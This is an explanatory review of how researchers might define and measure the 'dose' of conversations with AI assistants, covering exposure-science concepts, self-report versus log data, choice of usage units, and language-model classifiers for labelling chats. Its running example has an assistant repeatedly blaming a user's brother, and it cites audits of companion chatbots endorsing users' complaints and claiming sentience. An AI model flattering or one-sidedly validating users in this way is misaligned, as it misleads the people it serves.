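# Defining the dose of an AI interaction for studies of its effects on users

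## What do exposure and dose mean when the thing studied is a conversation?

Researchers in psychology, medicine and political science study whether conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude ease or deepen loneliness, shift opinions, help with learning, or leave users unable to manage without them. Any such study has to state how much of the assistant each participant got. Toxicologists call that quantity a dose and can measure it in milligrams for a chemical, but a conversation has no agreed unit. Minutes and frequency of use are the easiest to count, and screen time researchers counted them long before chatbots. Studies could also record the topic, the user's emotional state, how often the assistant agrees with the user or argues for something, and the assistant's role in the user's life.

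The dose of a conversation depends on its content and the effect being studied, as well as its duration. Suppose two people each spend an hour with the same assistant. One is looking for a bug in a program, while the other describes a quarrel with her brother and repeatedly reads that he is to blame. The company's log shows sixty minutes for both. In a study of whether chatbots damage families, only the second person has been exposed, so the programmer serves as a comparison. If the study is instead about whether people lose the ability to find their own coding mistakes, the programmer has been exposed and the sister's dose is zero.

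### From source to effect

Exposure science, the study of people's contact with chemical, physical and biological agents, has long had to distinguish an ingredient from the duration of contact with it. The US National Research Council's *Exposure Science in the 21st Century* (2012) describes a field that had struggled with inconsistent uses of "exposure" and "dose" for more than twenty years. The International Society for Exposure Analysis (ISEA) had tried to settle the definitions by a vote. *Adoption of an official ISEA glossary* (Zartarian, Bahadori and McKone, 2004) sets out the terms that the society's members and board approved, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses much the same ones.

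A faulty boiler illustrates the chain from source to effect. The boiler is the source, and the carbon monoxide it gives off is the agent. The gas mixes into the kitchen air, and the amount in each cubic metre is its concentration. Exposure begins when that air meets a person's body at an exposure surface, which for breathing is an imaginary sheet over the nose and open mouth. The carbon monoxide the person then breathes in is the potential dose, and the part that passes through the lining of the lungs into the blood is the absorbed dose. The resulting headache is the effect, which EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) defines as a change in the organism "caused by exposure to an agent".

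The arithmetic is short. In EPA's *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment*, which date from 1992 and which the agency has since replaced, exposure is the area under the curve of concentration over time:

E = ∫ C(t) dt, from t₁ to t₂

If the concentration holds steady, exposure is concentration times duration. Two hours in air with 10 milligrams per cubic metre is an exposure of 20 milligram-hours per cubic metre. The potential dose also depends on the rate of intake. Someone who breathes half a cubic metre an hour takes in 10 × 0.5 × 2, or 10 milligrams. A person scrubbing a kitchen floor breathes more air than a person asleep in the same kitchen, so they get a larger dose from the same exposure.

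Exposure duration can also be much longer than the total time in contact. In the glossary's example, someone who is in contact with an agent for ten minutes a day, on 300 days of a year, has an exposure duration of one year but only fifty hours of contact. For an assistant, the year corresponds to tenure (how long a person has been a user) and the fifty hours to use.

### The same chain in a conversation

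| Step | Carbon monoxide | Conversation with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The boiler | The model, the company's instructions to it, and the user's own messages |
| Concentration | Milligrams per cubic metre of air | Share of the assistant's replies that have the feature under study |
| Contact | Air at the nose and mouth | Text on the screen |
| Potential dose | Amount the person breathes in | Amount the user reads |
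| Absorbed dose | Amount that enters the blood | What the user understands and takes seriously |
| Effect | Headache | A changed belief, mood or habit |

Suppose the sister gets 40 replies in her hour and 12 of them blame her brother. The concentration of blame is 0.3, the intake rate is 40 replies an hour, and the potential dose, if she reads everything, is 12 blaming replies. The programmer's potential dose is zero. The formula therefore works for conversations once someone has chosen the agent and written a rule for recognising it. Its weakness also carries over, since 12 blaming replies in the first ten minutes give the same total as 12 spread over the hour. EPA looks at concentrations as well as totals where a short peak might do harm, and researchers studying conversations may have to do the same.

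The analogy with chemical exposure becomes less reliable at absorption. A laboratory can measure the lead in a child's blood without knowing anything about how the child behaves, but a researcher has to ask a user whether she has absorbed the statement "your brother is being unfair." If she answers that yes, he is unfair, she has arguably shown the effect already. The concept of bioavailability, the extent to which a body can absorb what reaches it, is still useful. EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019) gives the example of lead, which young children absorb from the gut more readily than adults do. Similarly, two readers of the same reply may absorb different shares of it.

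Experiments on conversation therefore need three words for dose. The assigned dose is what the design meant a participant to receive. The delivered dose is what the assistant in fact said to that participant, as the transcript shows, and the perceived dose is what the participant noticed or reports. (Toxicologists use "delivered dose" in another sense: in EPA's *Exposure Calculations*, an online guide, it is the amount that reaches the place in the body where the harm occurs.)

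Which one to measure depends on the purpose. The National Research Council committee reasoned that measures close to the target are most informative about effects, and measures close to the source are most informative about how to control it. By that logic, a psychologist should favor measures of what the user took in, and a company that wants to fix its model should favor transcripts. EPA says the exposure measure must match the one behind the dose-response curve, so a curve from experiments that counted blaming replies can't be used to interpret a survey that counted minutes.

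A bigger difficulty is that users help to produce the conversation they are exposed to, whereas the person in the kitchen does not produce the carbon monoxide. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment on incivility in which some participants get a chatbot instructed to be rude. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to the rude chatbot and see the same opening message. The therapist steers the exchange back to politeness, while the troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. The experimenter randomised the instructions, but the rudeness each person met depended on their own traits, which are also likely to affect the attitudes that the experimenter measures afterwards. Randomisation therefore gives the effect of being assigned to the rude chatbot, but estimating the effect of a rude conversation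 requires further assumptions.

Conversations also change during use. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that an assistant with memory adapts to its user while the user learns how to phrase things for it, so both have changed between the tenth interaction and the five-hundredth. On their account, a study of one ten-minute chat has a "near-zero dose" of the relationship. Exposure science already accounts for some feedback, and the National Research Council's framework includes loops from outcomes back to new sources of exposure. Feedback is harder to account for when the loop closes within a single reply, as it can in a conversation.

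The terms "exposure" and "dose" can be applied to an assistant that may do good, because they were never limited to harmful agents. The reports behind the glossary of Zartarian and colleagues include worked examples on lycopene in tomatoes and manganese in a vitamin pill. EPA likewise uses "agent" for anything an assessor might measure, harmful or not, and defines a "stressor" as something that induces an adverse response. The dose-response curve for an assistant is, however, likely to differ in shape from that of a pollutant such as carbon monoxide, for which the best amount is none.

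### Ambient and personal exposure

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, carried this way of thinking over to AI as a whole. From air-pollution research they took the distinction between what is in the shared air and what one person inhales. Ambient AI exposure reaches people whether or not they choose to use AI: a program rules on an insurance claim, a triage system sets the wait in an emergency department, an algorithm ranks the news. Personal AI exposure is direct, voluntary use, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Someone who has never opened a chatbot can have plenty of ambient exposure, so a comparison group of "non-users" is not an unexposed group. The border leaks, as Parikh and colleagues concede, since a person scrolling through health posts that an algorithm picked is on both sides of it. Conversations with an assistant belong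 to personal exposure. (Labour economists use "AI exposure" for something else, the share of a job's tasks that AI can do.)

For personal exposure the framework has five dimensions:

- access: connection, devices and technical capacity
- tool portfolio: which systems a person uses, and through which channels
- intensity: how often and how long, and whether use is rising or falling
- purpose: education, work, health, emotional support or entertainment
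- dependency: how far the person relies on AI, and how acceptable that is in the person's surroundings

Data from a survey of 1,163 US adults show why a single number is not enough to describe exposure to AI. In the survey, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Health-related use followed a different pattern, with 30% of Black adults, 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults reporting it, though these subgroups were small.

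The five dimensions distinguish the sister from the programmer by purpose. But a third user, who also spends an hour on a quarrel with her brother and whom the assistant advises to ring him and apologise, can match the sister on every dimension, because the dimensions don't record what the assistant said. Parikh and colleagues do list model properties, such as bias profiles, on a separate institutional level, but those describe the tool, not what it said to one person in a given conversation. Their worked example also leaves out what was said. For a study of depression in 13- to 17-year-olds, they would measure exposure as twelve months of chatbot use, from self-report and app-usage logs. Dependency raises a separate problem, because reliance on an assistant may well result from using it. A researcher who includes reliance in the dose cannot then treat it as an outcome.

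Parikh and colleagues make a stronger case about the limits of short experiments, which typically take one narrow task as the exposure and measure the outcome soon afterwards. They compare this to studying diet through a single laboratory meal, which can reveal a mechanism but can't capture the consequences of eating that way for years. Some experiments last longer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports one study with a single exposure and another with daily interactions over four weeks, though four weeks is still brief compared with a habit of several years. Experiments do have one advantage over self-reported use, which is that the researcher knows what participants were exposed to.

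Parikh and colleagues also warn that their own analogy to pollution "risks pathologizing AI use". They expect benefits at moderate levels of use and harms at the extremes, but say that nobody yet knows the shape of the dose-response curve. A researcher who starts from the pollution analogy will be tempted to measure only harms and fit a straight line, and would then miss any benefit at moderate use.

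### Confounders, moderators and mediators

A definition of dose also has to exclude factors that are merely correlated with it. A confounder influences both the exposure and the outcome, and so can create a false link between them. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users of AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. An earlier psychiatric illness could produce that pattern by itself if it both led people to use a chatbot and raised their symptom scores, and Perlis and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They were able to check social media use, which was uncorrelated with AI use, and adjusting for it did not change the result.

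A moderator changes how strongly a given dose affects a person. Age may be a moderator in the same survey, which found a link between AI use and depressive symptoms among people aged 25 to 64 but not among younger or older people. Alternatively, people aged 25 to 64 might spend their time with AI differently, and the age pattern would then reflect a difference in dose that the survey did not measure.

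A mediator is a step through which an exposure produces an outcome. *Beyond Frequency* (Cao, Zhai and Zheng, 2026) surveyed 3,283 university students in China and found no overall association between how often they used AI and their depressive symptoms, but it identified two possible mediators. Frequent users felt more competent with AI, which was associated with fewer symptoms, and more anxious when they could not use it, which was associated with more. A survey taken at one moment cannot confirm that the use came first, then the feelings, then the symptoms, but it illustrates how a study may find no overall association when two opposing effects partly cancel.

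These labels depend on the research question. As Fresh and Shin write in a footnote, "One person's mediator is another person's causal object of interest." In the experiment with the rude chatbot, the rudeness of the actual exchange is a mediator if the treatment is the instruction to the model, but it is the dose if the question is about rude conversations.

### Three tests for a definition

A measure of dose should give similar results whoever applies it. Two coders with the sister's transcript and a written rule for "blames the brother", for example, should arrive at nearly the same number. But their agreement doesn't make the rule right. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults about AI-based mental health support, defines a heavy user as someone who turns to chatbots for that purpose every day, or for at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or for at least an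 hour on three or four. Anyone who applied that rule would get the same list of people, but the researchers still tried other definitions in case their results depended on the cutoffs they had chosen.

Some parts of an interaction are harder for researchers to measure than others. They can get minutes of use from logs or surveys, although people misjudge their own digital habits. Transcripts show what the assistant said, but AI companies hold most of them. There may be no record of what the user felt while reading. A definition of dose that depends on all of these could be correct in principle but impossible for most researchers to measure.

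Showing that a dose predicts an outcome is easier than showing that it causes one, but for frequency of use, even the evidence on prediction is mixed. Perlis and colleagues found a link with depressive symptoms, and Cao and colleagues did not. The two surveys used different samples and asked different questions. Cao and colleagues asked how often students used AI for study or work. When Perlis and colleagues separated use by purpose, personal use was significantly associated with symptoms, but work and school use was not. The two results may therefore agree, in which case frequency would predict an outcome only when researchers also knew the purpose of use. Neither survey can show cause. To do that, researchers would have to vary the dose deliberately, then check the transcripts to confirm that they had varied what their definition of dose describes.

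## Are minutes and messages a good enough measure?

For decades, researchers who studied television, video games and social media measured use mostly in hours. Hours can be measured with a single survey question, and they let researchers compare today's teenagers with those of ten years ago, or television with phones. Most academics also lacked access to ratings companies' television meters and social media platforms' server logs, so they often had to ask people. This method assumes that people know roughly how long they spend, and that one hour affects them much like another. Studies that count a person's minutes with an assistant make the same assumptions.

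### What people report and what logs record

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged digital media use from 44 studies, most of them about phones, with a combined sample of 52,007. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in logged use that self-reports account for, which is only about 14%.

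The averages were hardly more accurate. Average self-reported use was within 5% of average logged use in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so a researcher can't correct a survey by reducing every answer by the same percentage.

*How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2020) compared survey answers with Facebook's server logs, which were available because two of the four researchers worked at the company. Almost 50,000 users in 15 countries each answered one of ten survey questions. People asked to state their typical hours per day answered four on average, while the logs showed 1.3, and only 5% of them came within 10% of their logged figure. People asked about visits tended to report too few. The best question, a multiple-choice item on visits per day, had a correlation of 0.42 with the logs. Respondents' confidence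 was almost unrelated to their accuracy, and on most questions about time the heaviest users made the largest errors.

The effect of misreported hours on a study depends on the kind of error. If people misjudge their hours at random, regardless of how lonely they are, a self-report that correlates 0.38 with true hours shrinks any correlation with loneliness to 0.38 of its real size. A true correlation of 0.30 would then show up as 0.11. Researchers might miss a real effect, but they would seldom find one that wasn't there. However, if lonelier people overestimate their hours more than others do, a survey will show a link between hours and loneliness even where none exists.

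Some of the error in self-reported use seems to be related to how people feel. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compares 495 adolescents' estimates of their social media time with the time an app on their phones recorded. Internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, were associated with their estimates for the past year but not with the recorded time. For externalizing symptoms, such as aggression and rule-breaking, the two measures gave almost the same small association. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* describes a similar pattern across the wider literature, where studies that link heavy screen time to low well-being have typically used self-report, and studies with device logs more often find weak correlations or none.

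### From time to content

Even a perfect log of hours doesn't show what content a person encountered. The communication researcher Michael Slater argued in 2004 that exposure should mean the extent to which people have encountered particular messages or kinds of content. By 2016, when Claes de Vreese and Peter Neijens returned to the problem, audiences used so many devices and channels that hours spent with any one of them were a poor guide to what a person had seen.

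Byron Reeves, Thomas Robinson and Nilam Ram went furthest beyond measuring screen time with what they call the screenome, a record of one person's life on screens. Software builds it by taking a screenshot every five seconds while the device is in use. The record preserves the content, its order and the rapid switching between apps, all of which a daily total hides. It also leaves researchers with a vast number of private images to label.

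Other researchers divided social media use more simply, into active use (posting, commenting, messaging) and passive use (scrolling and reading). They hypothesized that active use makes people feel connected and passive use makes them envious. Patti Valkenburg and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found that most studies supported neither claim. One likely reason is that the categories are still too coarse, since a kind note to a friend and an insult to a stranger both count as active. The division would be even less useful for assistants, because almost everyone who uses a chatbot has to write to it and would count as active.

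The researchers who did the most to test self-reports of time reached a similar view. Ernala and colleagues write that how people spend their time on a platform often matters more for well-being than how long they spend, and Parry and colleagues want research to focus on specific behaviours rather than total duration. In an early example for AI, Cao and colleagues found no link between students' overall frequency of use and depressive symptoms, but the associations differed across the eight purposes they asked about separately.

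### Do people know how much they use an assistant?

Self-reports and logs can agree quite well on whether someone used AI at all. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial that allowed some students to use AI and gave them ChatGPT accounts. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to the account logs, and by 60.9 according to the students' own answers. The students were less accurate about what they had used AI for. Their answers matched the logs fairly well on asking for explanations, but they reported drafting and editing with AI less often than the logs showed, perhaps because those uses look most like cheating.

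In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone who had access to a chatbot, the discrepancy was reversed, and teachers reported more use than the logs recorded. This may be partly because the logs missed some use. In a survey at the end of the study, 40% of respondents said they had lent their phones so that other teachers could use the chatbot. When a teacher asked a question on a borrowed phone, the logs did not record it under her name.

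People may also forget use that is rare. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed workers on Prolific, a site where people take part in paid studies. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. The researchers also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers and found such use in 68% of them. The groups aren't directly comparable, because everyone in the second used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of those surveyed. But if those weekly users behaved like the 408, and nobody else had ever used AI on a study, around 43% of those surveyed should have said yes.

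Embarrassment does not obviously explain the gap, because a survey method that concealed individual answers raised the figure only to 14%, and that increase could be due to chance. The workers in the observed group had used AI on just 1% of their submissions, which would be easy to forget. The histories were also incomplete, because 76.5% of the people who donated them used another AI service more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues had no record of that use.

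People make larger errors when they describe the pattern of their use. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 people to rank the ways they used AI for personal questions, then ran a classifier over the 140,834 messages those people had sent. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to make a decision third, but it was the most common use. Some of the mismatch may arise because participants and the classifier applied the categories differently, although 92% of participants agreed afterwards that the analysis reflected their use accurately.

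In the same data, the number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year, so an accurate answer to any question about a "typical" day would soon be out of date.

### Frequency of use and depression

Perlis and colleagues surveyed US adults and measured exposure by frequency of AI use. Respondents rated how often they used AI on a seven-step scale from never to multiple times a day, and more than half chose never. Respondents also completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks from 0 to 27. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it multiple times a day scored 0.86 points higher.

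According to a local news report, MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds*, the researchers described this as a "dose-response" relationship. The journal article doesn't use the term, and its estimate falls slightly between the two highest categories of use. The confidence intervals (0.55 to 1.62 for daily use, 0.35 to 1.37 for more frequent use) are wide enough to allow a rise, a fall or a plateau.

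The frequency categories may not rank people by exposure. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening belongs under "every day", one category below someone who looks up three words over breakfast, because the three lookups count as separate uses.

A clear gradient would have been some evidence that the link is causal. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill included it in his 1965 list of considerations for judging causation, since an agent that does harm will usually do more harm in larger amounts. But a gradient can also arise if people turn to a chatbot more often the worse they feel. The most frequent users would then have the highest depression scores even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Social isolation could produce the same gradient by increasing both chatbot use and depression. Perlis and colleagues measured use and symptoms in a single survey, and they write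 that their results are equally consistent with causation in either direction or in neither.

Critics also questioned the self-reports. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study*, David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, suggested that better measurement might reduce the already small effect to zero. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, said that people with depression tend to overestimate their technology use. The criticism depends on this bias inflating the association, because purely random errors would usually have weakened it, and correcting them would make it stronger. Without logs from the same respondents, nobody can tell which kind of error dominates.

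### Two weeks without an assistant

An experiment can settle which way the causation runs by changing people's AI use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to stop. They screened 7,900 people in the United States for those who had used ChatGPT for at least a month, used it as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, browsed mainly in Chrome, and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of the 625 participants. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

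The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to fourteen days without AI assistants and 319 to one day without them. They chose one day over none so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study, to limit dropout and the influence of participants' expectations. A Chrome extension blocked 36 assistant websites. The researchers also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which covers all devices. For other assistants used on a phone, they relied on participants' own reports.

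Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). This small effect would move a person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. The fourteen-day group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact, but showed no significant change in emotional state or general well-being. Two weeks after the study period ended, with everyone free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

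In the fourteen-day group, 86% completed the final survey of the study period, compared with 74% of the one-day group, possibly because fourteen days of abstinence earned a bonus of $80 and one day only $5.71. This uneven dropout can create a false difference between groups, but the result was similar when the researchers reweighted the data to allow for it. Of those who finished, 92% of the one-day group and 81% of the fourteen-day group complied fully, so almost one in five of the fourteen-day finishers received less than their assigned dose of abstinence.

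Zhao and colleagues then examined whether the benefit depended on participants' earlier use. If minutes are the dose, it should depend on daily use, because giving up three hours a day removes 42 hours of use over the fortnight, while giving up 15 minutes a day removes three and a half. Yet daily time made no detectable difference to the fall in loneliness (coefficient 0.002, p = 0.965). Loneliness did fall further among people who had started using ChatGPT earlier (−0.109, p = 0.021). Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant may become more embedded in people's routines over time, so that doing without it changes more of their day.

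This is direct experimental evidence against using daily minutes as the dose, but comparing the two p-values overstates its strength. Both measures were self-reported, and people can probably recall when they opened an account more accurately than they can estimate their daily minutes. If participants' estimates of time were only as accurate as those in the meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues, measurement error would shrink an effect as large as the one for tenure from −0.109 to about −0.04. The published coefficient and p-value for daily time imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.1, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. By the same rough calculation, the coefficients for time and tenure don't clearly differ, even though only one is statistically significant.

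Reports and logs diverged for these participants at the follow-up. Two weeks after the study period, the fourteen-day group reported spending considerably less time with AI than the one-day group did (−0.434, p < 0.001). But in the ChatGPT usage data that 326 participants shared, the two groups did not differ significantly in minutes, messages or sessions. The smaller sample and the lack of data on other AI tools may explain part of this difference. People who had just gone two weeks without AI may also have felt they had cut down more than they had.

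Another limitation is that recruitment excluded light users. Because every participant's use exceeded 15 minutes a day, the researchers couldn't detect an effect that rises steeply over the first few minutes and then levels off. Tenure could vary much more, from one month to about three and a half years, because ChatGPT had been available since November 2022.

It is also unclear what tenure is a proxy for. Zhao and colleagues randomised abstinence, not tenure, so people who signed up in 2022 may differ from later users in ways that affect how they respond to a break. Long-standing users have also had more time to accumulate hours, and the researchers tested daily time and tenure separately but did not test cumulative hours, which depend on both. They could test minutes more fairly by using the logged data that about half of their participants shared. The best test would randomise minutes,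 which OpenAI and MIT did not do in their four-week trial, where users chose their own hours.

### Which quantity to count

A researcher with complete logs no longer needs to ask people about their use, but she still has to choose a unit. Her choice can decide who counts as a heavy user. The invented figures below describe one week for four people.

| User | Active days | Sessions | Minutes | Messages sent | Words read or heard |
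|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman typing about a quarrel with her brother | 1 | 1 | 60 | 40 | 9,000 |
| A cook checking quantities | 7 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1,000 |
| A commuter practising Spanish by voice | 3 | 3 | 90 | 200 | 6,750 |
| A programmer giving jobs to an agent | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 600 |

The cook is the heaviest user by active days and sessions, the commuter by minutes and messages, and the woman with the quarrel by words. If each of the programmer's two sessions starts six hours of work by the assistant, it works far longer for him than for any of the others, though he is away for nearly all of that time.

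The number of minutes recorded depends on the rule for when to stop counting. Ernala and colleagues stopped at a person's last click, scroll or keystroke if nothing more happened for 30 seconds. That works for a feed that people scroll through constantly. But a 400-word chatbot reply takes more than a minute and a half to read, and if it fits on the screen, the reader may not touch anything, so the same rule would leave out time she spent reading. Counting every minute the window is open would include time she spent away from the screen.

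Counting messages avoids the problem with measuring minutes and captures brief use that minutes barely register. In 40% of the submissions where Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance, the worker had exchanged just one message and reply with ChatGPT. But messages vary in length, from the word "yes" to a pasted contract. Speaking produces many short turns, which is why the commuter's total is so high. A researcher who pools voice and text by message count will therefore overstate the exposure of people who talk to the AI.

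Minutes are more informative for voice than for text because a listener can't skim, but they include silences and the time when the user is speaking. Word counts come closest to the potential dose and allow a comparison between voice and text. However, a log records what the assistant produced, and people skip much of a long answer, particularly if it contains code or a document they plan to file away.

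Sessions and active days are poor measures of amount but better measures of habit. To count sessions, a researcher has to decide how long a pause ends one. Ernala and colleagues used 60 seconds and got similar results with 300, but someone may return to a conversation with an assistant after an hour and continue the same thought. Active days need no such rule and are easier to remember, but they understate the differences between people. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, the median teacher used the chatbot on one day a month and sent three queries, while teachers at the 90th percentile used it on five days and sent 21, which is five times as many days but seven times as many queries.

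The best unit also depends on how the assistant is supposed to affect people. If the worry is that time with a chatbot replaces time with friends, minutes are the right unit whatever the conversation is about. But some participants in Zhao and colleagues' study said that during the two weeks they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe. A chatbot supplies a recipe in seconds, while a mother might have stayed on the phone for half an hour. If assistants make people lonelier by replacing such requests, the dose is the number of requests that would have gone to another person, and minutes would be a poor measure of it even if they were logged perfectly.

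The amount of contact and the amount of work differ even more when people use agents. The twelve hours the agent worked unattended hardly count in a study of persuasion or loneliness, because the programmer only typed the instructions and read the few hundred words that came back. But in a study of whether he is losing the ability to program, those hours may be the most important part of the exposure, because the agent did work that would have given him practice. A researcher could measure that dose by how many hours the tasks would have taken him to do himself, which none of the five units in the table measures.

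## What can software detect in a conversation, and how reliably?

A program can count minutes and messages without interpreting them. Counting the replies that blame the brother requires reading them, and people send AI assistants far more messages every day than any team could read. Researchers therefore give the job to another language model, with a written rule for what to look for. This classifier can estimate the delivered dose in millions of conversations, but it makes mistakes, and when the feature is rare, most of the replies it flags can be false positives.

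### How a language model labels a conversation

A classifier of this kind is mostly a prompt, a page of instructions into which a program pastes the conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical example from OpenAI. The prompt contains one question, such as whether the assistant's message uses a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie", followed by some general rules. For instance, a story that the user is writing doesn't count, and a message too short to judge may get a no. The conversation comes next, with asterisks marking the message the model must judge and earlier messages included for context. The model answers yes, no or unsure, and a program adds up the answers.

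The wording of a coding rule can decide the result. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, gives every chatbot reply exactly one code, with separate codes for comforting the user's feelings (emotional validation) and endorsing the user's beliefs. If a user complains about a partner and the chatbot agrees ("Sounds like his priorities are elsewhere"), the rule codes the reply as emotional validation. If coders treated complaints about brothers the same way, all 12 replies that blame the sister's brother would get that code, and a study of agreement would record none of them.

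Reliability also depends on how much text the model is given. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) sorted chats by the kind of activity they served, and its classifier did substantially better when it was first given several conversations from the same user. A message such as "he did it again" is hard to label without the earlier conversation about the quarrel.

### Emotional cues on ChatGPT

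OpenAI's pet-name question is one of 25 in a set called EmoClassifiersV1. Five broad questions cover the whole conversation and check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and possible dependence on the assistant. The other twenty are narrower and run only if a related broad question gets a yes. Twelve of these concern the user's messages (for example, whether she shares personal problems or says she prefers the chatbot to people), six concern the assistant's (for example, whether it makes demands or claims to be sentient), and two concern an exchange between them, such as one in which the assistant accepts the title of boyfriend or wife. Running the broad questions first saves computing because most conversations have little emotional content, but any conversation they miss also gets a no on all the narrower questions.

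The sister's hour with the assistant would probably get the labels "Sharing Problems" and "Seeking Support". The questions about the assistant mostly concern warmth and attachment, so the labels could fail to show that it blamed her brother 12 times.

When the software labels messages one at a time, a single yes makes the whole conversation positive. A user's score is the share of her conversations that are positive. Phang and colleagues point out that this rule favours false positives in long conversations, and a little arithmetic shows how strongly. If a classifier wrongly says yes to 1% of messages, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 5% of conversations with five messages, 33% of those with 40, and 87% of those with 200. They suggest an adjusted score:

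adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

N is the number of labelled messages, m is the number that got a yes, K is the length of a standard conversation, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is the chance that K messages picked at random include at least one yes. With K set to 5, one yes among 40 messages scores 0.125 instead of 1. In their data, the adjustment lowered the scores of the heaviest users relative to everyone else, but the overall pattern remained. They reported the unadjusted scores because those are simpler to interpret.

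In the analysis of everyday ChatGPT use, the model read each conversation in a single pass and applied roughly 36 million labels to over 3 million conversations. The "nearly 40 million" interactions reported in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) are close to the number of labels, not of conversations. The analysis focused on users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and compared a random group with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

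Even among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most users triggered most labels in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The labels appeared regularly in the top tenth of users, and for a few users they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore represent almost none of them accurately. A study that recruits a few hundred ordinary users may include hardly anyone with a large dose of emotional conversation.

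OpenAI also surveyed users and received 4,076 responses, and for around 400 people the researchers could compare answers with labels. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations labeled as showing affection, support-seeking and similar behavior. This is some evidence that the labels reflect real differences between users, but it doesn't measure their accuracy. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and published no error rates. They present the output as descriptive statistics and don't claim high precision for any one conversation.

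In a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, the same labels showed whether the assigned dose matched the delivered one. Of the 981 people who completed the trial, some had a voice assistant instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", some had a formal and distant voice, and some had text only. The engaging voice triggered more of the assistant labels than the formal one, but text triggered more than either, so ranking the groups by their instructions alone would have misidentified which one received the most emotional replies. Users' own messages showed no clear difference between the two voices.

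### Finding patterns nobody asked about

A fixed list of questions can find only what its writers thought of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to start from the conversations instead. For each conversation, the software records several attributes, called facets, such as the language, the number of turns or the task. It counts some facets directly and has Claude write short summaries of others. It then turns the summaries into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts near each other, and groups them into clusters. Claude reads samples from each cluster, gives it a title and description, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy.

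Nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations in this kind of research. Claude leaves private details out of the summaries and descriptions, the software drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and another prompt checks what remains. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on the system, gives the example of a cutoff that drops clusters with fewer than 50 chats. The cutoff protects people with unusual problems but also removes those problems from the results. Tamkin and colleagues say that the system isn't useful for studying rare behaviours and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

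In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. That is a good result, but sorting chats by broad topic is easy. Telling a chat about cookery from one about tax law takes much less judgement than deciding whether a reply flatters the user.

By 2026 Anthropic was calling the system Anthropic Insights and running it for outside researchers, who write their own questions about each conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns them against questions that force an answer. If asked to criticise every conversation, Claude will find some fault in each, however small, and the clusters will overstate how often things go wrong. Researchers can avoid this by allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic withheld all the results for one question from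 a group at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

### Picking out the emotional conversations

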